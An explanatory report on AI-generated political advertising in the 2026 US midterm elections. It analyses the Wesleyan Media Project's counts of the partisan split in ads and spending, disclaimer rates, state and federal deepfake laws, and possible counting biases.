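# Republican dominance of AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm campaigns

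## How campaign ads are bought, and what counts as AI-generated

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, halfway through President Donald Trump's second term. The elections covered all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and 36 of the 50 state governorships. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The Wesleyan Media Project ("Wesleyan" for short) is an academic group that tracks US political advertising. One of its directors, Erika Franklin Fowler, remarked in the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) that Republicans were defending their majorities at a time of low presidential approval and public worry about the cost of living.

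The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which American campaigns spent substantial money on AI-generated ads, meaning political ads made or altered at least partly with AI tools. Republican candidates and their allies paid for about four fifths of the ones Wesleyan found. Interpreting a figure like this requires knowing who buys political ads, where they run, and what the term "AI-generated" covers.

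### Who pays, and where the ads run

Candidates buy ads through their own campaigns, and party committees, such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee, buy them in races the party wants to win. Outside groups buy the rest. The best-known kind is the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its ads with a candidate. Some buyers do not fit neatly into these categories, such as a "victory fund" that coordinated with Senator John Cornyn's campaign in Texas and spent over $5.5 million in two weeks in May 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) lists it under a separate heading, "coordinated".

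Outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the big Senate races. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that between 28 September and 11 October, they accounted for $82 million of the $100 million spent on ads in Ohio and $74 million of the $96 million in Texas. Outside groups also get less for their money, because federal law entitles only candidates to a television station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, said that Republicans were paying more per ad in Senate races because they depended more on outside groups.

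A party's share can differ depending on whether a count is of ads (distinct videos), airings (each showing of a video) or spending (the estimated cost of showing it). One video might account for thousands of airings and millions of dollars, while another runs online for a week on a few hundred dollars. Measuring by spending will tend to make the share look larger for whichever side buys more through outside groups.

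Campaigns still rely heavily on broadcast television, along with cable, satellite and radio. Connected TV (CTV) is video that reaches a television set through a streaming device, set-top box or app. In Wesleyan's tables, "digital" means paid placements on Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. Wesleyan looks for AI-generated ads on broadcast, CTV and digital, and takes its cost estimates from AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political ads.

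Trackers that record ad spending miss a lot of AI-made campaign video, however widely it is watched, because posting a clip is free. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes two cases from the spring. A supporter of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, made slick AI videos that drew wide attention to Pratt. In Oregon, Jonathan Lockwood, who was seeking a Republican nomination for Congress, posted a series of AI videos on Facebook, one of which had more than 300,000 views by July.

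### From stock footage to deepfakes

One mild use of AI is to replace stock footage. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of two people shaking hands. Ad-makers once licensed such clips from a library and can now generate them. This probably deceives no one. The same is probably true of an ad by Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running for Congress in Illinois, in which former representative Bobby Rush gave an endorsement in an AI-enhanced voice. Cancer had weakened Rush's vocal cords, as the reporter Tiffany Hsu explained to Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

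Other AI-generated scenes are cartoonish and show real politicians doing things no viewer could take for fact. Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, ran an ad made entirely with AI in which a rival inflates a hot-air balloon with his breath, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). A later Axios article, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), described the Pratt videos as working more like memes than like deepfakes.

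A deepfake is realistic AI-made video or audio of a real person doing or saying something they didn't. The term is narrower than "AI-generated" but still covers ads that differ in how much they invent. In a March 2026 ad, the Republican senatorial committee showed an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Texas, reciting his old social media posts. The ad used real posts but fabricated the recital. Axios found that a later ad from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, also started from real remarks but changed some of the wording. An ad in a Kentucky primary invented an entire event, a date between a Republican congressman and two Democratic congresswomen.

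More elaborate uses of AI are not always more deceptive. Axios also reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat in the Texas Senate primary, used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one of her ads. The change might be a few seconds of background, with no opponent shown and no invented speech, but it gives viewers a false idea of how many people were there, while the balloon misleads no one about a fact. The cases differ in whether a real person appears, whether that person agreed to it, whether a viewer could take the scene for real, and whether the words or events are true. A count of "AI-generated ads" doesn't reflect these differences, so the handshake and the invented date each add one to the total.

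The label also covers uses of AI that are hard to detect. Michael Franz, another of Wesleyan's directors, said in the project's May release that its staff catch obvious deepfakes but "miss less obvious uses of AI". *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that political professionals have used AI to draft scripts, analyse data and write fundraising emails. If AI wrote the script and a film crew shot the ad, nothing on screen will show that AI was used, and it will pass as an ordinary ad.

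### Federal rules

AI-generated ads would be much easier to count if federal law required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, but it does not. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that candidates' radio and television ads generally have to state who paid for them, but the main campaign finance statute does not specifically regulate AI in ads.

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces that statute, for a rule, and 52 members of Congress urged it to require disclaimers in ads that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. In September 2024 the commission voted not to start writing a new rule. It instead issued an interpretive rule that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI as to any other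 technology, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban concerns people who falsely claim to act for someone else's campaign, so an attack ad that names its true sponsor would seem to fall outside it, even if the footage is fake.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and considered rules for deepfakes in television and radio ads, Hsu told Glueck. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) noted that two months before the election, federal law still did not require AI-generated ads to be labeled. A House bill introduced in July, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, would require a statement in any political ad with images, audio or video made by generative AI. The House referred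 it to committee. Axios reported in June that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress.

### State rules

The remaining rules come from the states and from any conditions the social media platforms attach to political ads. Greenwood, writing for a trade magazine in October 2026, reported that 30 states require some sort of disclaimer. The figure is close, but it probably counts states with any protections against political deepfakes, not only those that require disclaimers. Maryland became the thirtieth state with such protections in May, when its governor signed a law on political deepfakes, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana followed in June. The entries in Public Citizen's *Tracker* add up to 31 states, excluding a Hawaii law that a court struck down and a Massachusetts law that expired. MultiState's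 *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31 for July.

Three of the 31 states, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban deceptive political deepfakes even if the ad carries a disclaimer. MultiState also puts Oregon in that group, but this looks like a mistake, since VanderHart and a Montana Legislature summary both describe Oregon's law as a disclaimer rule. Excluding the three bans, the number of states that require a disclaimer is closer to 28 than 30.

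The typical state law requires labels only on AI material realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and often only during the 90 days before an election. It applies to whoever paid for or sponsored the ad. News organisations, platforms and satire are usually exempt. In most states, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue to have the ad taken down. California lets anyone sue, Maryland lets only the state enforce its law, and penalties elsewhere range from small fines to prison, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

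A few states require more. California requires political committees to use the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado requires the file's metadata to include the name of the AI tool and the time of creation. The compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026) says Tennessee's 2026 law covers any political ad made even partly with generative AI. By that description, an AI-generated handshake needs a notice in Tennessee but not in most of the country.

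Greenwood reports that only 27 percent of the AI-generated ads on Wesleyan's October list carried a disclaimer. An ad without one did not necessarily break a rule. It may have run in a state with no disclaimer law or before the period the law covers, or its AI content may have been too trivial or too silly to require a disclaimer.

Several of the most contested states had no law on AI in campaign ads. Bills failed in Georgia and Iowa in 2026, and others were still pending in Ohio and North Carolina in mid-June, according to Public Citizen. All four states had competitive Senate races, and Ohio's was the most expensive in the country. Texas has had a ban since 2019, but it covers only the last 30 days before an election. A Texas bill to require disclosure in ads that use AI failed in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Paxton's ad with an AI version of Talarico appeared by early September, well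 before the 30-day period began. The ad carried a notice, 20 seconds in, that AI had generated some of the video, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

Where a law does apply, disputes start with its exemption for satire. Oregon requires a disclaimer on "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" if it shows something that did not happen. One of Lockwood's unlabelled videos shows the state's governor, with glowing red eyes, and a congresswoman, with claws, tormenting children in front of a winged goat. Lockwood denied breaking the law, pointed to its exemption for satire and parody, and seemed ready to argue that the videos were too outrageous to mislead anyone. If that argument holds, the law applies mainly to plausible fakes and hardly at all to outrageous ones. That is defensible for a law against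 deception, though it may not be what people expect from a law on AI in campaign ads.

The case also shows how slowly such laws can work. A Democratic candidate in another district complained on 15 May, and Lockwood lost the primary later that month. The state was still investigating when VanderHart wrote in July, and the most a judge could impose was a $10,000 fine.

In 2024, a federal judge blocked much of a California law against deceptive election content on free-speech grounds, and Minnesota's ban faces a similar challenge. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that he was not sure AI-specific laws were making much difference. Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, says they drew support from both parties in every state that passed one. It accuses the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress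 of trying to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal protections.

### The 2024 starting point

Wesleyan identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to both Rogelberg and Greenwood. In April 2025, Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators, on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures, that campaigns were not yet using deepfakes much. After the 2026 election, the journalism institute Poynter put the midterm total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck 2026). AdImpact's estimate for all campaign advertising had passed $10 billion by late October, Dale Leal reports, so AI-generated ads made up about 2 percent of the money.

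The 2024 figure may be too low. Wesleyan called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so it may have searched the earlier cycle less thoroughly, and ad-makers in 2024 had even less reason to label their use of AI. But the increase is too large for undercounting to explain. Even if Wesleyan had missed nine tenths of the 2024 spending, the true figure would have been under half a million dollars.

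## How many AI-generated ads each party ran

By 11 October 2026, about three weeks before the election, Wesleyan had found 220 AI-generated ads, which ran in 34 states and cost more than $137 million to show. Greenwood reported that Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the ads (about 178) and Democratic sponsors for 12 percent (about 26). The Republican side accounted for a larger share of the spending, 88 percent, according to Rogelberg.

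Greenwood and Rogelberg both took their figures from Wesleyan's October release, so neither article independently confirms the other. The total that circulated after the election probably comes from the same list. Most of what is known about the size of the gap therefore depends on how Wesleyan finds the ads and what it counts as their cost.

### How Wesleyan builds its list

The fullest description of the method is in the September release, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). An ad can get onto the list in four ways:

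- It carries a disclaimer, which Wesleyan's staff search for.
- A journalist has reported that it contains AI.
- AdImpact has reported that it contains AI.
- Wesleyan's own coders suspect it. They watch television and digital ads to record what is in them, and many are student research assistants. When a coder flags an ad as likely to contain AI, the team has to confirm it before it counts.

The release mentions no second check for ads found in the other three ways. Ads with a disclaimer hardly need one, but ads found through news reports might, though the ones reporters write about are usually fairly obvious uses of AI.

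Wesleyan sorts the ads by the politics of whoever paid for them and adds up AdImpact's estimates of what each ad cost to show. The party label therefore refers to an ad's sponsor rather than its target. In May, Michael Franz gave the example of an ad from the race for governor of Maine, in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. An ad like that counts as Republican or Democratic depending on who bought it, and in a primary the buyer may well be another Republican.

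The $137 million is what campaigns spent on showing ads that contained some AI-generated material. If two seconds of a 30-second ad are an AI-made handshake, the total includes the whole cost of showing the ad. It excludes the cost of making the ad, which is probably small for AI footage. Rogelberg's description of AI in political ads as "a nine-figure budget line" can therefore be misread as meaning that campaigns spent that much on AI itself.

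Wesleyan's description of the party categories changed slightly during the year. In May it referred to "conservative or Republican" and "liberal or Democratic" sponsors, and in September to Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups on one side and pro-Democratic sponsors on the other. The wording could affect how single-issue groups are classified. Protect Progress, for example, backs Democrats who favour the cryptocurrency industry, so it is plainly pro-Democratic but less clearly liberal. Few ads can have been affected, since sponsors that fit neither side never accounted for more than about an eighth of the list.

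### The counts from May to October

The table combines May figures from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), September figures from the same project, and October figures reported by Greenwood and Rogelberg. The Democratic share of October spending is a maximum because it includes all spending outside the Republican share.

| | 28 May | 4 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads found | 33 | 164 | 220 |
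| Estimated spending | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | $137 million |
| Republican share of ads | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Democratic share of ads | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Republican share of spending | not given | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of spending | not given | 14% | at most 12% |
| Ads with a disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

The percentages work out to about 23 Republican and 6 Democratic ads in May, 131 and 18 in September, and 178 and 26 in October. The Republican count was nearly four times the Democratic count in May and about seven times in September and October. The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from groups advertising on issues.

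The rise in the Republican share from 70 to 80 percent is less significant than it looks, because the May list had only 33 ads and each one accounts for three percentage points. If Republicans had paid for three of the ten ads from other sponsors, their share in May would have been 79 percent. Wesleyan did not publish party shares of spending in May, but it described the imbalance in September as only "a bit more significant" than the earlier one.

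In September, Democratic sponsors ran 11 percent of the AI-generated ads but accounted for 14 percent of the spending. They spent an average of about $620,000 per ad, compared with about $510,000 for Republicans. By October the Republican average had risen to about $680,000, while the average for all other sponsors combined was about $390,000. Spending varied widely between ads, and with only 18 Democratic ads in September, one or two expensive ones could have raised the Democratic average considerably.

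The list grew fivefold between May and September, partly because the Wesleyan Media Project was searching more thoroughly. The project noted in May that its coders had only just started and had not caught up with the ads already on air. At that stage the list relied on disclaimers, reporters and AdImpact, and the staff were watching mainly for deepfakes. By September they were also looking for other AI visuals.

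Campaigns were also using more AI. Travis Ridout pointed out in May that 20 of the 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April, or two or three new ads a week. The dates when ads first ran are better evidence of growth than the length of the list. Over the summer the list grew by about nine ads a week, but it is hard to say how much of the faster growth came from campaigns running more AI ads and how much from coders finding more of them. Average spending per ad fell from about $600,000 to $490,000 over the same months, possibly because the coders were picking up cheaper ads that no reporter had written about.

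The growth is smaller when compared with that of political advertising as a whole. In May, AdImpact estimated that just under $2 billion had been spent so far in the cycle on ads in congressional and governors' races. Spending on the AI-generated ads on Wesleyan's list equaled about 1 percent of that. By the election it equaled about 2 percent of total ad spending, though that total covers more kinds of race. Spending on AI-generated ads grew more than ninefold in those five months, while total spending grew about fivefold.

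### What the list gained between September and October

The counts are cumulative, so a change in the latest ads has only a small effect on the overall shares. Subtracting the September figures from the October ones gives a better idea of what was new.

| | September | October | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ads | 164 | 220 | 56 |
| Republican ads (80%, then 81%) | 131 | 178 | 47 |
| Democratic ads (11%, then 12%) | 18 | 26 | 8 |
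| All spending | $80 million | $137 million | $57 million |
| Republican spending (83%, then 88%) | $66.4 million | $120.6 million | $54.2 million |

Republican sponsors account for 47 of the 56 added ads, or about 84 percent, and for about 95 percent of the added money. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true shares could be from 82 to 86 percent for ads and from about 93 to 97 percent for money. Spending by all other sponsors, including Democrats, rose by about $3 million.

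The calculation assumes that Wesleyan dropped no ads from the list and moved none from one side to the other. It also measures what Wesleyan learned in those five weeks, which may differ from what campaigns did during that time. Ridout told Dale Leal that the project was adding newly identified ads "virtually every day". Some may have been older ads that the staff found late, and adding those would also add all their past spending to the total.

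A good part of the $57 million probably went to ads that were already on Wesleyan's list in September, since those ads could keep running and spending on them kept rising. If it had all gone to the 56 added ads, they would have cost about $1 million each, twice the September average. The 95 percent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of who was behind the newly recorded spending, but a less reliable one of who was behind the newly made ads.

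The list grew by about nine ads a week over the summer and by ten or eleven a week in September and early October, but recorded spending rose from about $600,000 a day to about $1.5 million a day. Much of that increase reflects the approach of the election. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's figures, all the congressional and governors' races together drew about $210 million of advertising in two weeks of late May, while Senate races alone drew more than twice that in the two weeks to 11 October.

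On 24 October, Dale Leal reported a lower total of over $100 million and more than 200 ads, although Wesleyan had published the $137 million figure nine days earlier. The lower figure was Ridout's own estimate, made about a month after the September count by adding "more than $20 million" to the $80 million. The two figures do not really conflict, since his was a rough minimum and Wesleyan's was a proper tally.

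### The total after the election

Deck cites Loreben Tuquero of Poynter for the post-election total of $187 million, and adds that 90 percent "of the ads" came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 90 percent is much more likely to be a share of the money, since the Republican share of ads would otherwise have had to rise from 81 to 90 percent in about three weeks.

The reasoning depends on Tuquero's figures continuing Wesleyan's list, which seems probable. If "more than 3,000 times" in Deck's comparison with 2024 means 3,000 to 4,000 times, the 2024 figure was about $47,000 to $62,000, which is consistent with Wesleyan's.

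In October the list had about 42 ads from sponsors who were not Republican. For those ads to make up only a tenth of the list, it would need to have grown to about 420 ads. That would mean adding 200 ads in three weeks, all from Republican sponsors, after adding 56 in the previous five weeks. Any new Democratic ad would raise the total needed.

The figures are more plausible if the 90 percent refers to money. The Republican total would be about $168 million of the $187 million, up from $121 million in October. Republicans would account for about $48 million of the $50 million added since then, or 95 percent, the same share as in the five weeks before. The overall total would have grown by about $2.2 million a day, up from $1.5 million, which is a plausible increase for the last stretch of a campaign.

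The most likely final split in spending is about $168 million on the Republican side and $19 million for everyone else. The number of ads has no comparable final figure. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), an index of its releases, lists two more before the vote, on 29 and 30 October, but their headlines and summaries cover Senate spending and government ethics and give no new count of AI-generated ads. The best figure for the Republican share of ads is therefore the 81 percent from mid-October, since the 90 percent is a share of spending.

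### AdImpact as a check on Wesleyan

AdImpact also identifies ads that contain AI, but a party breakdown from AdImpact would be only a partly independent check on Wesleyan's. Some ads are on Wesleyan's list because AdImpact reported them, and every spending estimate on the list comes from AdImpact.

Two trackers could publish different Republican shares without either being wrong. On Wesleyan's list, Republicans accounted for 70 percent of ads in May, and for 81 percent of ads and 88 percent of spending in October. Trackers could differ by more than ten points because they counted at different dates, or because one counted ads and the other dollars. They might also differ on how much AI an ad needs before it counts, or on which races and media to include. Wesleyan's AI list leaves out radio, so a radio ad with a cloned voice would not be on it.

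A more independent check would have people examine a sample of all political ads for AI, whether or not anyone had already flagged them. Wesleyan's coders do something close to this, but the published totals combine the ads they found with those that came from reporters, disclaimers and AdImpact. Readers therefore can't see the party split among only the ads the coders found, which would help show whether the list over-represents one party's ads.

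### How many ads carried a disclaimer

The share of listed ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 percent in May to 31 percent in September and 27 percent in October. About 16 of the first 33 ads had a disclaimer, compared with about 35 of the 131 added over the summer and eight or nine of the 56 added by mid-October.

The change in method explains the fall in the labelling rate at least as well as campaigns becoming less open about AI. When the coders had barely started, ads with disclaimers could be found by searching for the notice, but an ad without one could get onto the list only if a reporter or AdImpact had noticed it. Labelled ads were therefore overrepresented in the May list, and the rate fell as the coders worked through the rest and added unlabelled ads.

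If anything, state laws should have raised the rate in the autumn, once the 90-day periods before the general election began. But primaries have their own 90-day periods, so the laws also covered some of the spring ads. The coders may also have found mostly minor uses of AI, which the typical law does not cover.

Even 27 percent is probably an overestimate for all AI-generated ads. Wesleyan lists some ads because they have a disclaimer, so it probably misses far fewer labelled ads than unlabelled ones.

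Sponsors also spent more per ad on the ads without disclaimers. In September, these made up 69 percent of the ads and accounted for 78 percent of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. That comes to about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $345,000 per labelled one. One possible reason is that several of the most expensive Senate races were in states with no disclaimer law. Another is that costly, conventionally filmed ads may use a little AI in the background that sponsors see no need to disclose.

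Wesleyan's October totals imply that at least two thirds of the Republican ads on its list had no disclaimer, and the share could have been as high as 90 percent. The May and September releases do not break the disclaimer rate down by party. But about 160 ads had no disclaimer and only about 42 ads came from sponsors who were not Republican, so at least about 118 of the unlabelled ads must have been Republican. Democrats ran only about 26 ads, so the totals are consistent with their having labelled all of them or none.

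## Whether the gap could come from the counting or from total spending

Wesleyan's list could lean heavily Republican even if both parties used AI in the same share of their ads. Trackers might be worse at spotting Democratic AI ads, or Republicans might have bought more advertising of every kind. Both are probably true to some extent, so the question is how much of the gap they can explain.

### How many ads trackers would have had to miss

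Wesleyan's October list had about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones. If the true numbers were equal, a Republican ad would have to be nearly seven times as likely as a Democratic one to end up on the list. If Wesleyan found every Republican ad, it would have to have missed 152 Democratic ads and found only about one in seven. Wesleyan surely missed some Republican ads too, which would raise the number of Democratic ads it must have missed. If it missed half the Republican ads, each party's true total would be 356, and Wesleyan would have missed 330 Democratic ads.

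A smaller bias would still shrink the gap. The table shows what the Republican share of the two parties' ads would be at different levels of bias. The middle column assumes that Wesleyan missed no Republican ads, but the shares would be the same if it had missed some.

| How much likelier a Republican ad was to be found | Democratic ads missed | True Republican share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0 | 87% |
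| Twice as likely | 26 | 77% |
| Three times | 52 | 70% |
| Five times | 104 | 58% |
| Nearly seven times | 152 | 50% |

Republican sponsors would still have spent more if the numbers of ads had been equal. By October, they had spent about $104 million more on AI-generated ads than all other sponsors combined. The other sponsors' ads averaged $390,000 each, so 152 more Democratic ads at that average would add only about $59 million. Closing the spending gap would take about 270 more.

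There are good reasons to expect some bias against finding Democratic ads. Wesleyan's staff miss the subtler uses of AI, so they will undercount a party that uses it discreetly. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) observed in June that AI appeared almost exclusively in attack ads, often showing opponents doing something embarrassing. Politicians shown in these ads have a strong reason to tell reporters, and Wesleyan finds some of the ads it lists through news reports. Nobody has the same reason to complain about an AI-made street scene behind a smiling candidate. This difference may also explain the *Examiner*'s observation, since journalists are more likely to hear about attack ads.

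The ads with Bobby Rush's restored voice and Jasmine Crockett's enlarged crowd are only two examples, and reporters found both, but they fit the idea that Democrats used AI in ways that are harder to notice.

Online ads could be another source of bias. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, describes an attempt to collect examples from Meta's and Google's public ad archives. Both archives display a small "digitally created" label, but the data researchers could export didn't include it, so the team had to look through the ads by hand. It ended up with 71 examples of AI use, many of which had already been in the national news.

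If online ads are harder to check, trackers will miss more of the ads from whichever side advertises more online. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that, up to 9 August, Senate candidates spent 26 percent of their ad money on digital platforms, compared with 11 percent for outside groups. Democrats relied more on candidates' own campaigns, so a larger share of their advertising may have been online. Missing these ads would affect the number of ads counted more than the spending total, because digital platforms received only about 14 percent of the money in congressional and governors' races.

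Wesleyan's own series offers a rough test. If Democrats had been running many ads with subtle AI, their share should have risen once the staff began looking for more than deepfakes. Instead, Democrats had about 12 of the 131 ads added over the summer (9 percent, half their May share) and about 8 of the 56 added by mid-October (14 percent). The May share rested on six Democratic ads, so the drop means little, but the wider search didn't uncover a large number of previously missed Democratic ads. However, the search could only find AI that a careful viewer can see.

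### Evidence of discreet use

Most of the evidence suggests that Republicans use AI more than Democrats in ways the public doesn't see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, and to scan social media for shifts in opinion. Democrats had been much slower to adopt it and, with few exceptions, were not using it in ads. According to Greenwood, more Republicans than Democrats said they used AI every day in a survey of political consultants earlier in the year.

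This is only indirect evidence about the ads, since a consultant can use AI heavily for polling and email without generating any footage. But it would be odd if the party that used AI less for office work had used it just as much in its ads and hidden it far better.

Campaigns sometimes prefer to keep quiet about using AI. In Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says that clients who buy AI-written text messages don't want it known because some are protecting a trade secret and because it is unclear how the public will react. He adds that Democratic campaigns were more hesitant to try new technology. A campaign that expects its own voters to disapprove of AI has more reason to hide its use, but also more reason not to use it. Republicans were hardly open about it either, since most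 of their ads on Wesleyan's list had no disclaimer.

Trackers probably undercount Democratic ads more than Republican ones, perhaps by a factor of two. Correcting for that would lower the Republican share of the two parties' ads from 87 percent to 77. Closing the gap would take a factor of about seven, and nothing in the evidence suggests an undercount that large, at least for AI that viewers could notice.

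### A small part of all political advertising

The case is weaker for AI that viewers could not notice, because the ads in Deck's post-election total accounted for only about 2 percent of the more than $10 billion spent on campaign ads. The share was also low earlier in the year, at under 3 percent of ad spending on House, Senate and governor races. The AI-generated ads on Wesleyan's list had cost just under $80 million by 4 September, while all ads for those races had already cost $2.98 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The true share was lower than these figures imply, because total spending kept growing between the two dates.

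Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, gave a much higher figure, putting AI's share at nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm ads. That is too high by a factor of ten or more. If $137 million were a quarter of the total, campaigns would have spent only about $550 million on ads in the whole cycle. The Senate races in Ohio and Texas alone took in more than a third of that in two weeks.

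AI-generated ads were a small share of Republican advertising too. If each party's side accounted for half of the $10 billion, the $168 million that Republican sponsors probably spent on AI-generated ads would be about 3 percent of their advertising, and the Democratic share would be at most 0.4 percent. Some of the $10 billion went to ads that favoured neither party, so the real party totals were somewhat smaller and both percentages should be slightly higher.

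A small amount of undetected AI could close the gap between the parties. By the end, Republicans had spent about $149 million more than Democrats on AI-generated ads, which is 3 percent of $5 billion in Democratic spending. If that 3 percent went to ads with generated clips that nobody spotted, and Republicans had no such ads, the two parties would have spent the same amount on AI-generated ads. A share of 3 percent is not far-fetched, because an ad counts as AI-generated even if only a handshake in it is generated.

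It is much less plausible that only Democrats had ads with AI that nobody noticed. If each party had another $150 million in such ads, the Republican share of the two-party total would fall from about 90 percent to 65 percent, still a clear majority. Wesleyan's figures are therefore good evidence of a large gap in visible AI, which most of the public argument has been about, but much weaker evidence about trivial uses.

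### Each party's share of all ad spending

If Republicans spent more on ads of every kind, they would also spend more on AI-generated ads. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project counted $267 million of spending on the Republican side and $196 million on the Democratic side, a Republican share of 58 percent. Rogelberg reported that Republicans accounted for 88 percent of spending on AI-generated ads for the cycle up to 11 October.

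Republicans spent about $1.36 on Senate ads for every dollar Democrats spent, but at least $7.30 on AI-generated ads for every dollar Democrats spent on them. A dollar of Republican advertising was therefore at least five times as likely as a Democratic dollar to go to an ad known to contain AI. Republicans' higher total spending would have made an even split surprising, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap.

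The 58 percent covers two weeks of Senate races, while the AI list covers all offices and the whole cycle, so the comparison is not exact. The autumn weeks are a reasonable choice in one respect, since about 40 percent of the $137 million was added to the list after 4 September. But Republicans probably had a smaller share of ad spending over the whole cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) listed candidates' ad spending by party up to 10 May in the ten most expensive races each for governor, Senate and House. Across those 30 races, Democratic candidates had spent about $401 million and Republican candidates about $281 million, or 41 percent of the total.

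Without Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California, which had spent $154 million, the Republican share would be 53 percent. The figures leave out outside groups, which spent nearly as much as candidates did in this period and which the tables don't divide by party. But they cover about four fifths of all candidates' ad spending up to that date, so Republicans are unlikely to have had a big advantage in the spring that the autumn figures don't reflect. Using 58 percent for the whole cycle would, if anything, overstate how much of the gap total spending explains.

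No plausible Republican share of total spending comes close to 88 percent. Republicans had an unusually large advantage in the Texas Senate race in early October, with 73 percent of the spending. Their share was 62 percent in Ohio, and in Michigan the two sides spent about the same amount.

Changes over time don't fit total spending as an explanation either. The Republican lead in Senate spending shrank from $113 million in the second half of September to about $70 million in the next two weeks. In late October, pro-Republican spending dropped considerably in Georgia and North Carolina, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Yet the Republican share of newly recorded AI-ad spending seems to have held steady at about 95 percent.

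### Whether outside groups explain the difference

The spending argument might be stronger if it considered who paid for the ads. If outside groups use AI more than candidates do, and Republicans depend more on outside groups, Republicans would have more AI-generated ads even if each type of sponsor used AI at the same rate in both parties.

Republicans did depend on outside groups. In the ten Senate races that drew the most ad spending between mid-June and 9 August, Democratic candidates' campaigns spent about $69 million on ads and Republican candidates' campaigns about $14 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The pattern was even stronger in the autumn. The next table uses the project's figures for 28 September to 11 October to show how much of each side's advertising came from the candidate's own campaign. The rest came from outside groups, plus some ads that candidates and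 parties paid for together.

| Senate race | Republican side | Share from the candidate's campaign | Democratic side | Share from the candidate's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $62 million | under 0.1% | $38 million | 18% |
| Texas | $70 million | 1% | $26 million | 64% |
| Michigan | $25 million | 3% | $24 million | 25% |

Texas is an example of how this came about. *'Politics is local'* (Cappelletti, Beaumont and Jalonick, 2026) reported in early September that James Talarico and allied groups had spent nearly $30 million on ads since the May runoff, while groups backing Ken Paxton had spent less than $3 million. Senate Republican leaders had asked President Trump's political team to help. MAGA Inc., the fund associated with Trump, had more than $400 million in August and had just put $10 million into the race. Over the next three weeks, the race drew more than $112 million of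 advertising, 82.5 percent of it from outside groups, and Paxton's campaign still spent almost nothing. Federal law caps donations to candidates, so wealthy backers of a candidate with little money can pay for a large ad campaign only through a group.

Relying on groups also made Republican ads more expensive. Candidates are entitled to the lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, but stations can charge groups market prices, which rise as election day approaches. The effect was noticeable but fairly small. In the two weeks to 11 October, Republicans accounted for 58 percent of Senate ad spending but only 54 percent of the two parties' spots on broadcast television, 146,000 against 122,000. Higher prices can't explain much of the AI gap, because they raise the Republican share of both total spending and AI-ad spending. They also don't affect the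 number of distinct AI ads, of which Republicans had 81 percent.

Groups may have more reason than candidates to use AI footage, though this is an inference. Because of the ban on coordination, a super PAC can't invite its candidate to a film shoot, and generated footage is one way to fill the ad. Groups also run many attack ads, where the *Washington Examiner* saw most of the AI use. Federal candidates must say in their television ads that they approve the message, which ties them personally to any deepfake, while a group has no name on the ballot to protect. According to the *Examiner*, the Republican PAC Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign with a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress.

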